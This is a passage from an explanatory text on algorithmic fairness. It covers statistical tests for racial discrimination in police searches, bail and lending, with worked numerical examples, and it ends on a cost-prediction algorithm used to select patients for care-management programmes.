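Lung tests have changed more slowly. New York City's coalition of health systems persuaded the American Thoracic Society to update its recommendations on race in these tests. But five of the eight institutions that had chosen to work on the tests were still planning the change in 2024, according to the Digital Medicine Society. The California Health Care Foundation says such delays happen because clinicians, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers each control part of the process.

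For heart disease, dropping race could have the opposite effect on Black patients. The older calculator estimated a higher risk for them than for otherwise similar patients, so KFF worried that doctors might prescribe them too many statins. The American Heart Association has since released equations called PREVENT, which don't use race. When Coots and colleagues removed race from the older calculator by averaging its predictions across races, it underestimated Black patients' risk, and some would have missed out on statins that could help them. But a new set of equations built with other health measures may do better.

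KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) reports that more and more hospitals and medical specialties are giving up tools that use race. As with the kidney and heart equations, removing race can move Black patients towards treatment in one tool and away from it in another, which suggests that each change needs its own assessment.

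## Police searches: how to test for a double standard

Diabetes screening follows a published rule, so anyone can work out the threshold it applies to each group, but police officers have no such rule for deciding whether to search a car. An officer may require less evidence to search a black driver than a white one. A gap in error rates can't establish this, because an officer who applied the same standard to everyone would often produce the same gap. Researchers have to infer the officer's thresholds from records of searches and what those searches found.

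### Becker's test and its flaw

The simplest approach, called a *benchmark test*, is to compare how often police search each group. But one group may have given officers more grounds for suspicion, and the records rarely contain everything an officer saw. The economist Gary Becker instead proposed an *outcome test*, which compares each group's *hit rate*, the share of searches that find contraband. If searches of black drivers succeed less often than searches of white drivers, police seem to be searching black drivers on weaker evidence.

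Becker's argument would work if it compared the least suspicious driver searched in each group. The hit rate is an average over everyone searched, so infra-marginality can mislead the test in both directions. Suppose police stop 1,000 white and 1,000 black drivers:

| Chance of carrying contraband | White drivers | Black drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 800 |
| 20% | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 100 | 0 |
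| 80% | 0 | 100 |

If police search everyone with at least a 10 percent chance of carrying contraband, they search 200 drivers in each group. They find contraband on 60 white drivers and 100 black drivers, so the hit rates are 30 and 50 percent. The outcome test wrongly indicates discrimination against white drivers, even though police use the same threshold for both groups.

Now suppose police raise the threshold to 30 percent for white drivers only. They search 100 white drivers and find contraband on 40. The hit rate for white drivers is still below the rate for black drivers, so the test still indicates discrimination against white drivers. But police now search black drivers with a 20 percent risk of carrying contraband and don't search white drivers with the same risk.

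Ayres and other economists and legal scholars found this flaw long before computer scientists did. In 2001 Knowles, Persico and Todd defended the outcome test with a model in which drivers respond to the police. If one group carries contraband more often, officers search it more, and its members start to carry less. In equilibrium the hit rate equals the threshold. Engel and Tillyer objected that drivers would need to know exactly how likely police were to search them. In 2006 Anwar and Fang suggested comparing officers of different races. If no officers are prejudiced, those of each race should rank the groups in the same order. This test avoids the flaw in some cases, but it can't detect a prejudice that officers of every race share.

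### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues set out to estimate the thresholds themselves. For each stop they needed only the driver's race, the officer's department, whether the officer made a search, and whether the search found anything. Their *threshold test* assumes that each stop works like this:

1. The officer sizes up the driver and arrives at a probability p that the driver has contraband. Across drivers of one race in one department, these probabilities follow a curve with an average φ and a second number, λ, that sets how tightly they bunch together.
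2. The officer searches if p is at least t, the department's threshold for that race.
3. The search finds contraband with probability p.

The model then ties the curve and the threshold to the two rates in the records:

search rate = Pr(p ≥ t)

hit rate = average of p among drivers with p ≥ t

That leaves three unknowns (φ, λ and t) and only two known rates, too few to find t. In one of the paper's examples, police search 71 percent of red drivers and 64 percent of blue drivers, with hit rates of 39 and 44 percent. Thresholds of 30 percent for red drivers and 35 percent for blue would produce those figures. Thresholds of 30 percent for red and 25 percent for blue would also produce them if the blue drivers' risks were more spread out. The same records are therefore compatible with discrimination against either group.

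To get around this, the test pools departments. It builds each curve from one part that depends only on race (r) and another that depends only on the department (d):

φ for race r in department d = logit⁻¹(φᵣ + φ_d)

λ for race r in department d = exp(λᵣ + λ_d)

The two functions just keep the results in the permitted range. With 100 departments and four racial groups, there are 800 known rates. The restriction reduces the number of unknowns from 1,200 to 606. A computer then starts from loose assumptions about which values are plausible, samples many sets of values that fit the records, and averages the thresholds. The weak point is that the risk curves for black and white drivers must differ in the same way everywhere, while the thresholds can vary freely. If the real difference in risk varies from town to town, some of that variation may wrongly appear as a difference in thresholds.

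Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |

If a threshold is the burden of a search divided by the benefit of a find, searching at 7 percent makes sense only when the benefit of a find is at least about 14 times the burden of a search, compared with about seven times at 15 percent. Unless finding contraband matters more in a black driver's car, officers treated the burden of a search as roughly half as serious for black drivers.

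For black drivers, the benchmark and outcome tests both pointed to discrimination in 57 departments and contradicted each other in 42. The threshold test found lower thresholds for black and Hispanic drivers in nearly every department. The two older tests disagreed in Raleigh, where police searched 4 percent of black drivers and 2 percent of white drivers. The hit rates were 16 percent for black drivers and 13 percent for white drivers, so the outcome test suggested bias against white drivers. The threshold test estimated a lower threshold for black drivers (6 percent) than for white drivers (9 percent). In the threshold test's estimates, the higher hit rate for black drivers came from a small number who were very likely to be carrying contraband. Searches prompted by an officer spotting suspected contraband were three times as common in stops of black drivers as in stops of white drivers.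 Simoiu and colleagues admit that it is hard to know for sure which test is right about Raleigh.

The fitted model reproduced the search rates almost exactly and the hit rates to within about three percentage points. This is limited support, because very different thresholds can fit the same rates, as the example of the red and blue drivers shows. The researchers' further checks are more persuasive. The gap remained when they let thresholds vary at random from stop to stop, and when they ran the test separately by year, time of day, age and sex. When they replaced race with the day of the week or the season, they found little "discrimination", as expected.

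They also tried counting only searches based on probable cause, leaving out those that officers may have made because the driver was on probation. The estimates rose to 40 percent for white drivers, 38 for Asian, 21 for Hispanic and 8 for black drivers. The percentages depend on which searches are counted, so they are less trustworthy than the gap between white drivers and black and Hispanic drivers.

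A common objection to all such studies is that officers see things the data omit. The threshold test accounts for those that affect p, such as a driver's nervousness, because the curve already includes their effect. But it can't allow for unrecorded facts that legitimately change the threshold. If officers more often suspected cocaine when they searched black drivers and marijuana when they searched white ones, a lower threshold for black drivers might be reasonable. The North Carolina records don't list the suspected offence.

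### A faster version

Fitting the original model could take hours. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) replaced the model's curves with ones that are easier to compute. In the new version, everyone gives off a signal, and the signals of people with and without weapons follow two bell curves of equal width. The officer estimates risk from this signal. On 2.7 million stops of pedestrians in New York City, the running time fell from nearly two hours to under a minute, and the new thresholds closely matched the old ones (a correlation of 0.95). Within the same precinct, police consistently frisked (patted down for weapons) black and Hispanic pedestrians at lower thresholds than white pedestrians.

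Researchers have since used the fast version on traffic stops from across the country. In six city police departments, the average threshold for a search was 10 percent for white drivers and about 5 percent for black and Hispanic drivers. In eight state patrols, it was 21 percent for white drivers, 16 percent for black drivers and 14 percent for Hispanic drivers.

### Comparing people of equal risk

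When records describe each stop in detail, researchers can estimate each person's risk directly, without the curves. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues call their method *risk-adjusted regression* in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (2018). It is meant to replace the usual practice of controlling for everything in the records, which can hide discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion, although the diploma had little to do with the work. A study that controlled for education would have missed the unfair requirement, because it would have compared only workers with the same education. Ayres named this problem *included-variable bias*.

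Jung and colleagues first used all the recorded facts, including race, to estimate the chance that a frisk would find a weapon. Then they compared frisk rates among people with the same estimated chance. Finally, they calculated how much an unrecorded clue would have to matter to overturn the result.

They tried this on 2.2 million New York stops from 2008 to 2011. Police frisked 57 percent of the black pedestrians they stopped, 58 percent of the Hispanic ones and 44 percent of the white ones, so the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for the two minority groups. Controlling for everything in the records cut that ratio to 1.2, while controlling for risk alone raised it to about 2. One reason is that the white pedestrians police stopped were more likely to have a weapon (2.7 percent, against 1.5 percent of black and 1.7 percent of Hispanic pedestrians). Another is that officers often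 cited "furtive movements" and similar clues, which were correlated with race but did little to predict weapons.

The method assumes that frisked and unfrisked people with the same recorded facts are equally likely to carry a weapon. That is probably false, since officers also notice how people answer questions. But the gap remained even when Jung and colleagues allowed for an unrecorded clue that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. The method also assumes that finding weapons is the only good reason for a frisk. When the researchers allowed for different police policies in different places, the ratio for black pedestrians stayed at 2.0 and the ratio for Hispanic pedestrians fell from 1.9 to 1.6.

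A high ratio can also arise without a double standard. In simulated data where officers ignored race but relied on the same poor clues, the true ratios were still 1.6 for black and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians. The method detects treatment that risk doesn't justify, whatever the officer's motive.

### Judges assigned by chance

Bail is harder to study, because a court learns how defendants behave before trial only if a judge releases them. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used New York City's more or less random assignment of judges to cases. Different judges therefore see similar defendants, and the people released by the most lenient judges behave roughly as defendants in general would. The researchers used this to estimate the average risk of misconduct for each race and correct the comparison of release rates. They concluded that two-thirds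 of the gap in release rates between white and black defendants was due to the disparate impact of judges' decisions. Their measure includes discrimination through traits that only seem neutral.

They found evidence of racial bias and also of *statistical discrimination*, which means using race as a clue to risk. The threshold test ignores statistical discrimination by design, so an officer who used race accurately as a clue and applied one threshold to everybody would pass. The most accurate diabetes model uses race this way, but American police may not, except in special cases, such as when they have a reliable description of a suspect. For this reason, Arnold and colleagues warn in the 2020 version of their paper that outcome-based tests can't rule out every violation of discrimination law.

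### Combining two weak tests

The newest of the main methods needs only search rates and hit rates. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Johann Gaebler and Sharad Goel proved that the benchmark and outcome tests can't both be wrong if the share of people who belong to a given group only rises or only falls as risk rises. Under that condition, if police both search black drivers more often and find contraband on them less often, they must be using a lower threshold for black drivers.

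To see why, suppose police set the threshold at least as high for black drivers as for white drivers. The condition implies that one group is riskier than the other, both overall and among drivers above any shared cut-off. If black drivers are riskier, searches of them would succeed at least as often as searches of white drivers. If white drivers are riskier, police would search black drivers no more often than white drivers. Each case contradicts one of the two observations.

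The condition fails when one group's risks are much more spread out, so that its members cluster at both ends. This happens with the red and blue drivers when the blue threshold is 25 percent, and the combined test would then indicate police bias against the wrong group. The condition held approximately in data on loans, bar exams, COMPAS scores and police stops. Simulations based on those data also suggested that the test is nearly always right when it gives a conclusive result.

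Gaebler and Goel applied this test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the rest. The ordinary outcome test would have indicated bias against white people, relative to black people, in about a third of the agencies.

In exchange for this reliability, the test is often inconclusive, especially when base rates differ a lot. It would be inconclusive for black drivers in Raleigh, and for COMPAS, which flagged black defendants more often but with slightly more accurate flags. It would also miss the double standard in the table of 2,000 drivers, because police there search black drivers more often and those searches also succeed more often.

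### Who gets stopped in the first place

Tests of searches only cover what happens after a stop, so they would not detect a problem if police stopped black drivers on flimsy grounds and then searched everyone by the same standard. Pierson and colleagues therefore extended the threshold test to the decision to stop someone, using about 723,000 New York stops for suspected weapons. Because there is no record of the people police don't stop, the researchers assumed that officers encounter each racial group in proportion to its share of the census population. The estimated thresholds for a stop were about 6 percent for white pedestrians, 2 percent for Hispanic pedestrians and 1 percent for black pedestrians. Halving or doubling the assumed white share of the people police encounter hardly changed these estimates.

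Another approach, the *veil-of-darkness* test that Grogger and Ridgeway proposed in 2006, compares stops made in daylight with stops made after dark. If officers stop drivers partly because of race, black drivers should make up a smaller share of stops after dark, when race is harder to see. National records show such a drop. Some researchers have also run threshold tests on day and night stops separately. Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, found that this produces very different risk curves for day and night, although people's risks shouldn't suddenly change at dusk. Their version uses one curve for both and requires the night threshold to be no higher than the day threshold. In simulations, it detected more of the biased precincts but estimated the thresholds less accurately.

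The second requirement is hard to accept. If officers stop black pedestrians on weak evidence by day, darkness should raise that threshold towards the one they apply to everyone else, but the model rules this out. The simulated data also met the requirement, so the test's success on that data doesn't show that it is right about real officers.

Selection can matter even more at later stages. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) found discrimination against minority civilians in police use of force, assuming no bias in stops or encounters. With no discrimination in stops, a bias in encounters of just 1.06, where 1 means no bias, would be enough to explain the disparity.

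### One threshold, set too low

A department could pass all these tests by treating everyone badly. Police in North Carolina could have closed most of the gap by lowering the search threshold for white and Asian drivers to 7 percent too. They made roughly 185,000 searches in the 4.5 million stops, and about 130,000 of those found nothing. The change would have led to more fruitless searches without reducing the number of black or Hispanic drivers searched.

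In New York, even the riskiest pedestrians had only about a 10 percent chance of carrying a weapon, and police frisked more than 40 percent of those at the lowest risk. Jung and colleagues point out that officers could have found as many weapons with far fewer frisks by concentrating on the riskiest people, which would have spared many black and Hispanic pedestrians in particular. In 2013 a federal court ruled in *Floyd v. City of New York* that police had often stopped people without reasonable suspicion and had discriminated by race. Stopping more white pedestrians on equally weak evidence would not have remedied the lack of reasonable suspicion.

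## Lending: calibrated redlining and loans that harm borrowers

A bank can hold every applicant to the same threshold, use scores that are calibrated by race, and still turn away most of its creditworthy Black applicants, simply by leaving information out of the scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to discriminate and so scores applicants by ZIP code alone. They assume that Black and white applicants from the same ZIP code default about equally often, and that Black applicants live in ZIP codes where defaults are relatively common.

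Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a default risk of 10 percent or more, and the city has two ZIP codes, one in the north and one in the south. Within each ZIP code, the mix of risks is the same for both races.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 5% risk | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Applicants with a 30% risk | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Average risk, used as the score | 7.5% | 15% |
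| Decision | lend to all | refuse all |

Suppose 90 percent of white applicants live in the north and 90 percent of Black applicants live in the south. If the bank read the files, it would refuse 13 percent of white applicants and 37 percent of Black applicants. If it uses only ZIP codes, it refuses 10 percent of white applicants and 90 percent of Black applicants. More than half of all Black applicants have a 5 percent risk of default but are refused a loan. Yet the scores are perfectly calibrated, because people with a score of 15 percent default 15 percent of the time whatever their race.

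The scheme costs the bank money, since it passes up good loans in the south and makes bad ones in the north. Economists call this *taste-based discrimination*, giving up profit to avoid dealing with a group. The scheme closely resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods.

### Averaging risks together

The trick works with any set of people, not just neighbours. If a lender gives everyone in a set the set's average risk as their score, the scores stay calibrated, because that average is also the share who default. But if the average is above the lender's threshold, low-risk members are refused loans. The imaginary court that lost its files on one group harmed that group's low-risk members in the same way.

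Careless measurement can have the same effect. Corbett-Davies and Goel retrained their diabetes model with inaccurate ages and body mass indexes for Asian patients. The new risk estimates were still calibrated, but they moved towards the group's average of 11 percent. That average is far above the 1.5 percent threshold for a test, so the share of Asian patients above the threshold rose from 81 to 97 percent. At least 16 in every 100 Asian patients would take a test that a more accurate estimate wouldn't justify.

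Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest checking calibration with a regression that predicts outcomes from the scores and group membership. If the coefficient on group membership is about zero, the scores mean roughly the same thing in each group. Both the ZIP code scores and the noisy diabetes scores would pass this check.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, would catch the simplest version of the bank's scheme. The designer lists the groups to check, such as Black applicants, applicants under 30 and applicants who have never missed a payment. An algorithm looks for people in one of these groups who share a score but default at a rate too far from it, corrects their scores, and repeats until no such gaps remain. In the south, applicants who have never missed a payment might have a score of 15 percent but default only 5 percent of the time. The algorithm would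 lower their scores to 5 percent, and they would get loans.

This is only a partial remedy, because somebody has to choose the groups, and a bank that wanted to discriminate would leave payment history off the list. Small groups may also have too few defaults to give a reliable rate. No list of groups can make up for facts that nobody recorded. If a clinic has only inaccurate weights, it can't identify the patients whose true body mass index is low. An auditor trying to catch a redlining bank therefore has to find out what the bank knew about its applicants but didn't use.

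Demographic parity is a simpler check that compares lending rates across groups. It would block this bank's scheme, but a bank can also equalize lending rates by making loans that people can't repay.

### When a default hurts the borrower

Hardt and colleagues tested their criteria on American credit scores from 2003, assuming a bank that breaks even when 82 percent of borrowers at the margin repay. They compared each rule's profit with the most the bank could make with the best cut-off for each racial group. A single cut-off score for everyone earned 99.3 percent of that maximum, equal opportunity 92.8 percent, equalized odds 80.2 percent and demographic parity 69.8 percent.

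On these figures the cost of fairness falls on the bank, and equal opportunity looks fairly cheap. But borrowers who default also pay, in fees and in worse access to credit later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, added that cost to the model. Let p be an applicant's chance of repaying. The bank's average profit on the loan is

u = u₊p + u₋(1 − p)

where u₊ is the profit on a repaid loan and u₋, a negative number, is the loss on a default. The average change in the borrower's credit score has the same form:

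Δ = c₊p + c₋(1 − p)

Here c₊ is the number of points a borrower gains by repaying, and c₋ is the (negative) change after a default. Applicants the bank refuses keep their old score. The change in a group's mean score is the sum of Δ over everyone in the group who gets a loan, divided by the size of the group.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that repaying adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 150. A loan then raises the score on average only if p is above 67 percent. The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it breaks even at 80 percent. Group A is disadvantaged, and the table shows how many people out of every 100 in each group have each chance of repaying.

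| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B | Average score change | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 80 | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 70% | 20 | 0 | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 50% | 60 | 20 | −37.5 | −1.5 |

A bank that only wants profit lends to 20 percent of group A, and the group's mean score rises by 10.5 points. If it also lent to the people with a 70 percent chance of repaying, it would lend to 40 percent of the group and the mean would rise by 12 points, the maximum. Each further loan lowers the mean. The gain falls back to 10.5 points at a lending rate of 44 percent and to zero at 72 percent, and beyond that the group's mean score is lower than before any lending. Liu and colleagues call the graph of the change in mean score against the lending rate the *outcome curve*. They say a policy causes *relative harm* when the group does worse than under profit maximisation, and *active harm*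 when its mean score falls.

Profit maximisation never causes active harm in this model because the bank is assumed to need a higher chance of repayment to profit than the borrower needs to benefit. That assumption seems reasonable for a bank that loses most of the money when a borrower defaults. It's less reasonable for a lender that collects high fees or can seize a car. Such a lender may profit from loans that leave its customers worse off.

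### How group size decides the result

Demographic parity fixes the two lending rates to each other but leaves the bank to choose the common rate. Raising it from 40 to 80 percent means making good loans in group B, which earn 0.5 each, and bad loans in group A, which lose 1.5 each. The bank will do this if group B is more than three times as large. Equal opportunity instead requires the bank to lend to the same share of those who would repay in each group, which gives different results:

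| Size of B compared with A | Demographic parity: lending rate in A and mean score change | Equal opportunity: lending rate in A and mean score change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 40%, +12.0 | 40%, +12.0 |
| 3.5 times | 80%, −3.0 | 40%, +12.0 |
| 10 times | 80%, −3.0 | 85%, −4.8 |

Both criteria help group A when it is fairly large. If it is small, the bank would rather make some bad loans in A than give up many good ones in B, so both criteria hurt A. At sizes in between, only demographic parity hurts it. A criterion can also leave group A's mean unchanged. If only 72 of every 100 people in group B had a 90 percent chance of repaying, and the rest had a 50 percent chance, demographic parity with a large group B would set the common rate at 72 percent, and group A's gains and losses would cancel out.

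Liu and colleagues proved that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each produce all three results, and that neither is always better for the disadvantaged group. They also showed that equal opportunity improves group A's mean score whenever demographic parity does, if three conditions hold: the two groups' score distributions differ only in that one is shifted downwards, the chance of repaying rises linearly with the score, and lending to everyone above group A's average would still raise its mean. Under these conditions, for some group sizes, equal opportunity also improves the mean in cases where demographic parity causes active harm.

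Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group, which demographic parity never does if the bank was already lending to a smaller share of that group. This can happen when the chance of repaying varies widely within the disadvantaged group. Suppose that in group A, which is disadvantaged, 40 of every 100 people have a 95 percent chance of repaying and the other 60 have a 10 percent chance. In group B, half have a 90 percent chance and half a 70 percent chance. The bank lends only to the safer borrowers in each group, who make up 40 percent of A and 50 percent of B. Those loans reach 86 percent of the people in A who would repay but only 56 percent of those in B, because the rest of B's repayers are in the half with a 70 percent chance. If the groups are the same size, the cheapest way for the bank to equalize these shares is to cut its lending in A to 26 percent, which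 denies loans to 14 of every 100 people in A, each with a 95 percent chance of repaying.

### How far to trust the model

Liu and colleagues ran experiments on the 2003 credit scores, and the results agreed with their theory. But they assumed how repayment and default affect scores, so the experiments show only what could happen to real groups.

A group's mean credit score may also be the wrong thing to care about. Someone with a 50 percent chance of repaying might still want a loan to fix a car or start a business, and half of such borrowers will repay it. A bank that refuses them to protect their group's average score is making a choice that many would rather make for themselves. The model allows another measure of well-being, but then someone has to estimate how much a default harms a borrower and how much the loan benefits them.

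Another assumption of the model is that the bank judges applicants correctly. If it underestimates group A, it lends too little to them, and a criterion that increases lending is more likely to help. The redlining bank is an extreme case. The loans it doesn't make in the south are the ones that would raise borrowers' scores, so parity could do a lot of good, provided that the bank then read applicants' files to decide whom to accept.

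When the effects of loans are known, a lender can target them directly. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the lending rate that raises group A's mean score the most, subject to a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. In the main example, the bank would lend to 40 percent of the group and give up 10 units of profit for every 100 members. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) applies a similar idea to training a model. The designer defines a measure of how decisions later affect people and sets limits on it, and the algorithm looks for the most accurate model within those limits. Both methods depend on good evidence about what happens to borrowers afterwards. Banks have this evidence for their own customers but much less of it for the people they turned away.

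### Could fairer lending pay for itself?

The same dynamics can also support a fairness requirement. If a first loan helps someone become a better borrower, a bank that looks only at today's risk will lend too little. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) asked when a fairer rule also ends up better for the bank, in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*.

An applicant with a 79 percent chance of repaying falls just below the bank's break-even point of 80 percent, so lending to them loses 0.05 units on average. But if repaying that loan raises their chance of repaying the next one to 85 percent, the next loan earns 0.25 units on average. The bank makes the second loan only if the first is repaid, which has a 79 percent chance, so the second loan is worth about 0.20 units in advance. Over both rounds, the bank gains about 0.15 units on average from an applicant it would have refused.

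Valdrighi and colleagues proved a general version of this. They compare rules that give different weights to profit and fairness. Suppose fairness means reducing the burden on whichever group is worse off, and accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point leaves that person, on average, less costly to the bank than a refusal would. Then for every rule whose weight on fairness is below some level, there is a fairer rule that is at least as good for both profit and fairness, and strictly better for one of them, once each rule has had its effect on the population. In the 2003 credit data on white and Black consumers, rules with small fairness weights were worse in this way when the bank counted only the results of loans it made.

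The comparison leaves out what the bank loses on the first round of loans, though that loss is small near the break-even point. The argument also applies equally to both groups. A white applicant with a 79 percent chance of repaying is as good an investment as a Black applicant with the same chance, so a forward-looking bank has a reason to lower its threshold for both. If fairness instead means equal burdens, a bank may reach it partly by refusing more people in the better-off group, and it then loses the same kind of investment there. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore need two more conditions in that case: the gain in one group must outweigh the loss in the other, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the advantaged one.

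They also warn that if a bank measures its performance by accuracy, counting each refusal of a good borrower as an error, its record can improve because people default. Defaults turn borderline applicants into clearly bad risks, and the bank makes fewer mistakes about them. Such a bank could report that fairer lending had improved both its accuracy and its fairness, even though its customers' credit had got worse.

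Some defenders of group-specific standards also hope that easier credit would gradually even out wealth between groups. Liu and colleagues cite a similar argument about jobs, a 2018 model by Hu and Chen in which demographic parity in a temporary labour market leads to an equitable long-term outcome in the permanent one. For lending, the argument seems plausible where most people just below the threshold would repay, and weak where most would default. Both lending models track credit scores rather than wealth, so neither shows whether easier credit would narrow the wealth gap.

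### Refusing the best applicants

Under demographic parity or equal false positive rates, the most profitable rule is an ordinary threshold whose level differs by group, as in Broward County. This rule still favours the better applicants within each group, but predictive parity may not. It requires that the same share of borrowers repay in each group, and a bank may best achieve this by refusing a group's safest applicants.

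Suppose a repaid loan earns a bank 7 units and a default costs it 3, so the bank breaks even on a loan with a 30 percent chance of repayment. The bank has 1,000 applicants from a large group and 100 from a small one.

| Chance of repaying | Large group | Small group | Average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 40 | 6 |
| 60% | 500 | 0 | 3 |
| 50% | 0 | 60 | 2 |
| 40% | 500 | 0 | 1 |

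Every loan is profitable, so without a fairness requirement the bank lends to everyone and makes 2,360 units. But lending to everyone violates predictive parity, because 50 percent of borrowers in the large group repay, compared with 66 percent in the small group.

The bank could raise the large group's repayment rate to 60 percent by refusing the 500 applicants with a 40 percent chance of repaying. The small group's rate would still be too high, so the bank would also have to refuse 20 of that group's best applicants, and its profit would fall to 1,740. It would make 2,120 by leaving the large group alone and refusing all 40 of the small group's best applicants. Half the borrowers in each group would then repay, but the bank would be refusing people with a 90 percent chance of repaying while lending to people in the same group with a 50 percent chance.

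Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, call this an *upper-bound threshold* and proved when it is optimal. The proof starts by fixing the share of borrowers who repay, t, at the same level in both groups. If the bank makes n loans, its profit is

n × (7t − 3(1 − t))

Once t is fixed, the bank cares only about how many loans it makes, so it wants the largest set of borrowers in each group whose average chance of repaying is t. If t is above the group's base rate of repayment, the bank starts with the best applicants and works down until the average falls to t. If t is below the base rate, it starts with the worst applicants and works up until the average rises to t, which leaves out the best. The bank then picks the t that maximizes total profit. A small group with a high base rate is likely to be harmed, because the bank loses less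 by distorting its decisions there than in the large group.

Baumann and colleagues found this result in a simulation with the same profits and losses, where one group was a tenth the size of the other. The best rule lent to people in the large group with at least a 37 percent chance of repaying, and to people in the small group with at most an 84 percent chance. Given the distribution they used, this rule denied loans to roughly the safest eighth of the small group. When the groups were equal in size, the best rule set a minimum chance of repaying for both. Predictive parity then led to a stricter standard for the disadvantaged group, with a minimum of 44 percent for the group with the lower base rate and 8 percent for the other.

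They saw the same tendency in the COMPAS data. For a court that considers it ten times as bad to miss a reoffender as to detain someone harmless, the best single threshold was 15 percent. To equalize precision, the court would detain white defendants above 27 percent and everyone else above 5 percent. If the non-white group had been much smaller, the best rule that equalized precision would have released its highest-risk members. Predictive parity is therefore a bad target, although this doesn't mean that Northpointe's defence of COMPAS was wrong, since predictive parity held roughly without anyone enforcing it.

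The problem gets worse if the bank must also ensure that the same share of refused applicants would have repaid in each group. Baumann and colleagues showed that the best rule then refuses some applicants while lending to others in the same group who are less likely to repay, and that this happens in every group but one.

### When equal benefit backfires

Because parity can harm borrowers, one might instead equalize the benefit that each group gets from lending, rather than the number of loans. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) studies criteria of this kind. Each criterion assigns a value to each combination of decision and outcome for the person concerned, averages the values within each group, and computes a fairness score from the averages, such as the gap between the groups or the average for the worse-off group. Many familiar criteria fit this scheme, including demographic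 parity, equal false positive rates and predictive parity.

They proved that a rule uses a threshold in every group if no other rule does better on both the decision maker's goal and the fairness score, but the threshold may be an upper bound on p. The proof shows that if a rule doesn't use a threshold in some group, shifting decisions slightly between people at two levels of p can raise the decision maker's average gain while keeping that group's average benefit the same.

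For criteria that average over the whole group, it matters whether the decision helps some people and harms others. Demographic parity counts every loan as equally good for the borrower, so upper-bound thresholds never arise. They can arise when the effect changes sign somewhere between p = 0 and p = 1. Wilms and Heitz give the example of a treatment that saves patients who have a disease but has severe side effects in those who don't. With a value of 1 for treating a sick patient and −1 for treating a healthy one, the average benefit of treatment is

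p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is negative below 50 percent. In their simulation, the decision maker preferred to treat anyone with at least a 33 percent chance of being sick. Over most of the range of trade-offs between that goal and equal average benefit, the best rule for one group was to treat the patients *least* likely to be sick. This equalizes benefit by withholding treatment from the people it would help most.

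Loans in Liu and colleagues' model also help some borrowers and harm others. In the example, a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above 67 percent. A regulator who told a bank to raise both groups' mean scores by the same amount could therefore get the same perverse result. Liu and colleagues propose maximising the disadvantaged group's own mean score, which avoids this because it gives the bank no reason to keep anyone's score down.

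A regulator could also forbid lenders from preferring a worse applicant to a better one in the same group. In the treatment example, the decision maker would then have to give up much more to reach full equality, but few people would defend allowing such preferences. They are harder to notice than to forbid. No bank would write down a rule against its safest applicants, but Wilms and Heitz warn that an opaque model trained to balance profit and fairness might learn one. Their theorem covers only one fairness score at a time, so it doesn't apply to equalized odds, which combines two.

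A model can apply different standards to different groups even when group membership is hidden from it. Wilms and Heitz examined an existing algorithm that predicts whether adults earn more than $50,000 a year and tries to combine accuracy with equal selection rates, without access to the protected trait. When they worked out whom it selected at each level of estimated probability, they found a lower effective threshold for one group than for the other, presumably because other facts about people revealed their group. A lender that trained such a model could unintentionally use different cut-offs by race, even where the law forbids it to set them openly.

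## Care management for the sickest patients: when the score predicts the wrong thing

A threshold rule treats people alike only in what the score predicts. The best-known example of what can go wrong comes from American programmes that offer patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide which patients to offer them to. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

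Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the largest of these products at an academic hospital. Their data covered 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients, all insured, from 2013 to 2015. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, prescriptions and past costs but not race, to predict the cost of their care the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

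It was reasonable to try predicting cost, because insurers record it carefully, sicker patients usually cost more, and saving money was one of the programme's aims.

### One standard for cost, two for illness

The scores were roughly calibrated for cost. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and care for white patients cost $4,995. In the top 5 percent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At any given score, they also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

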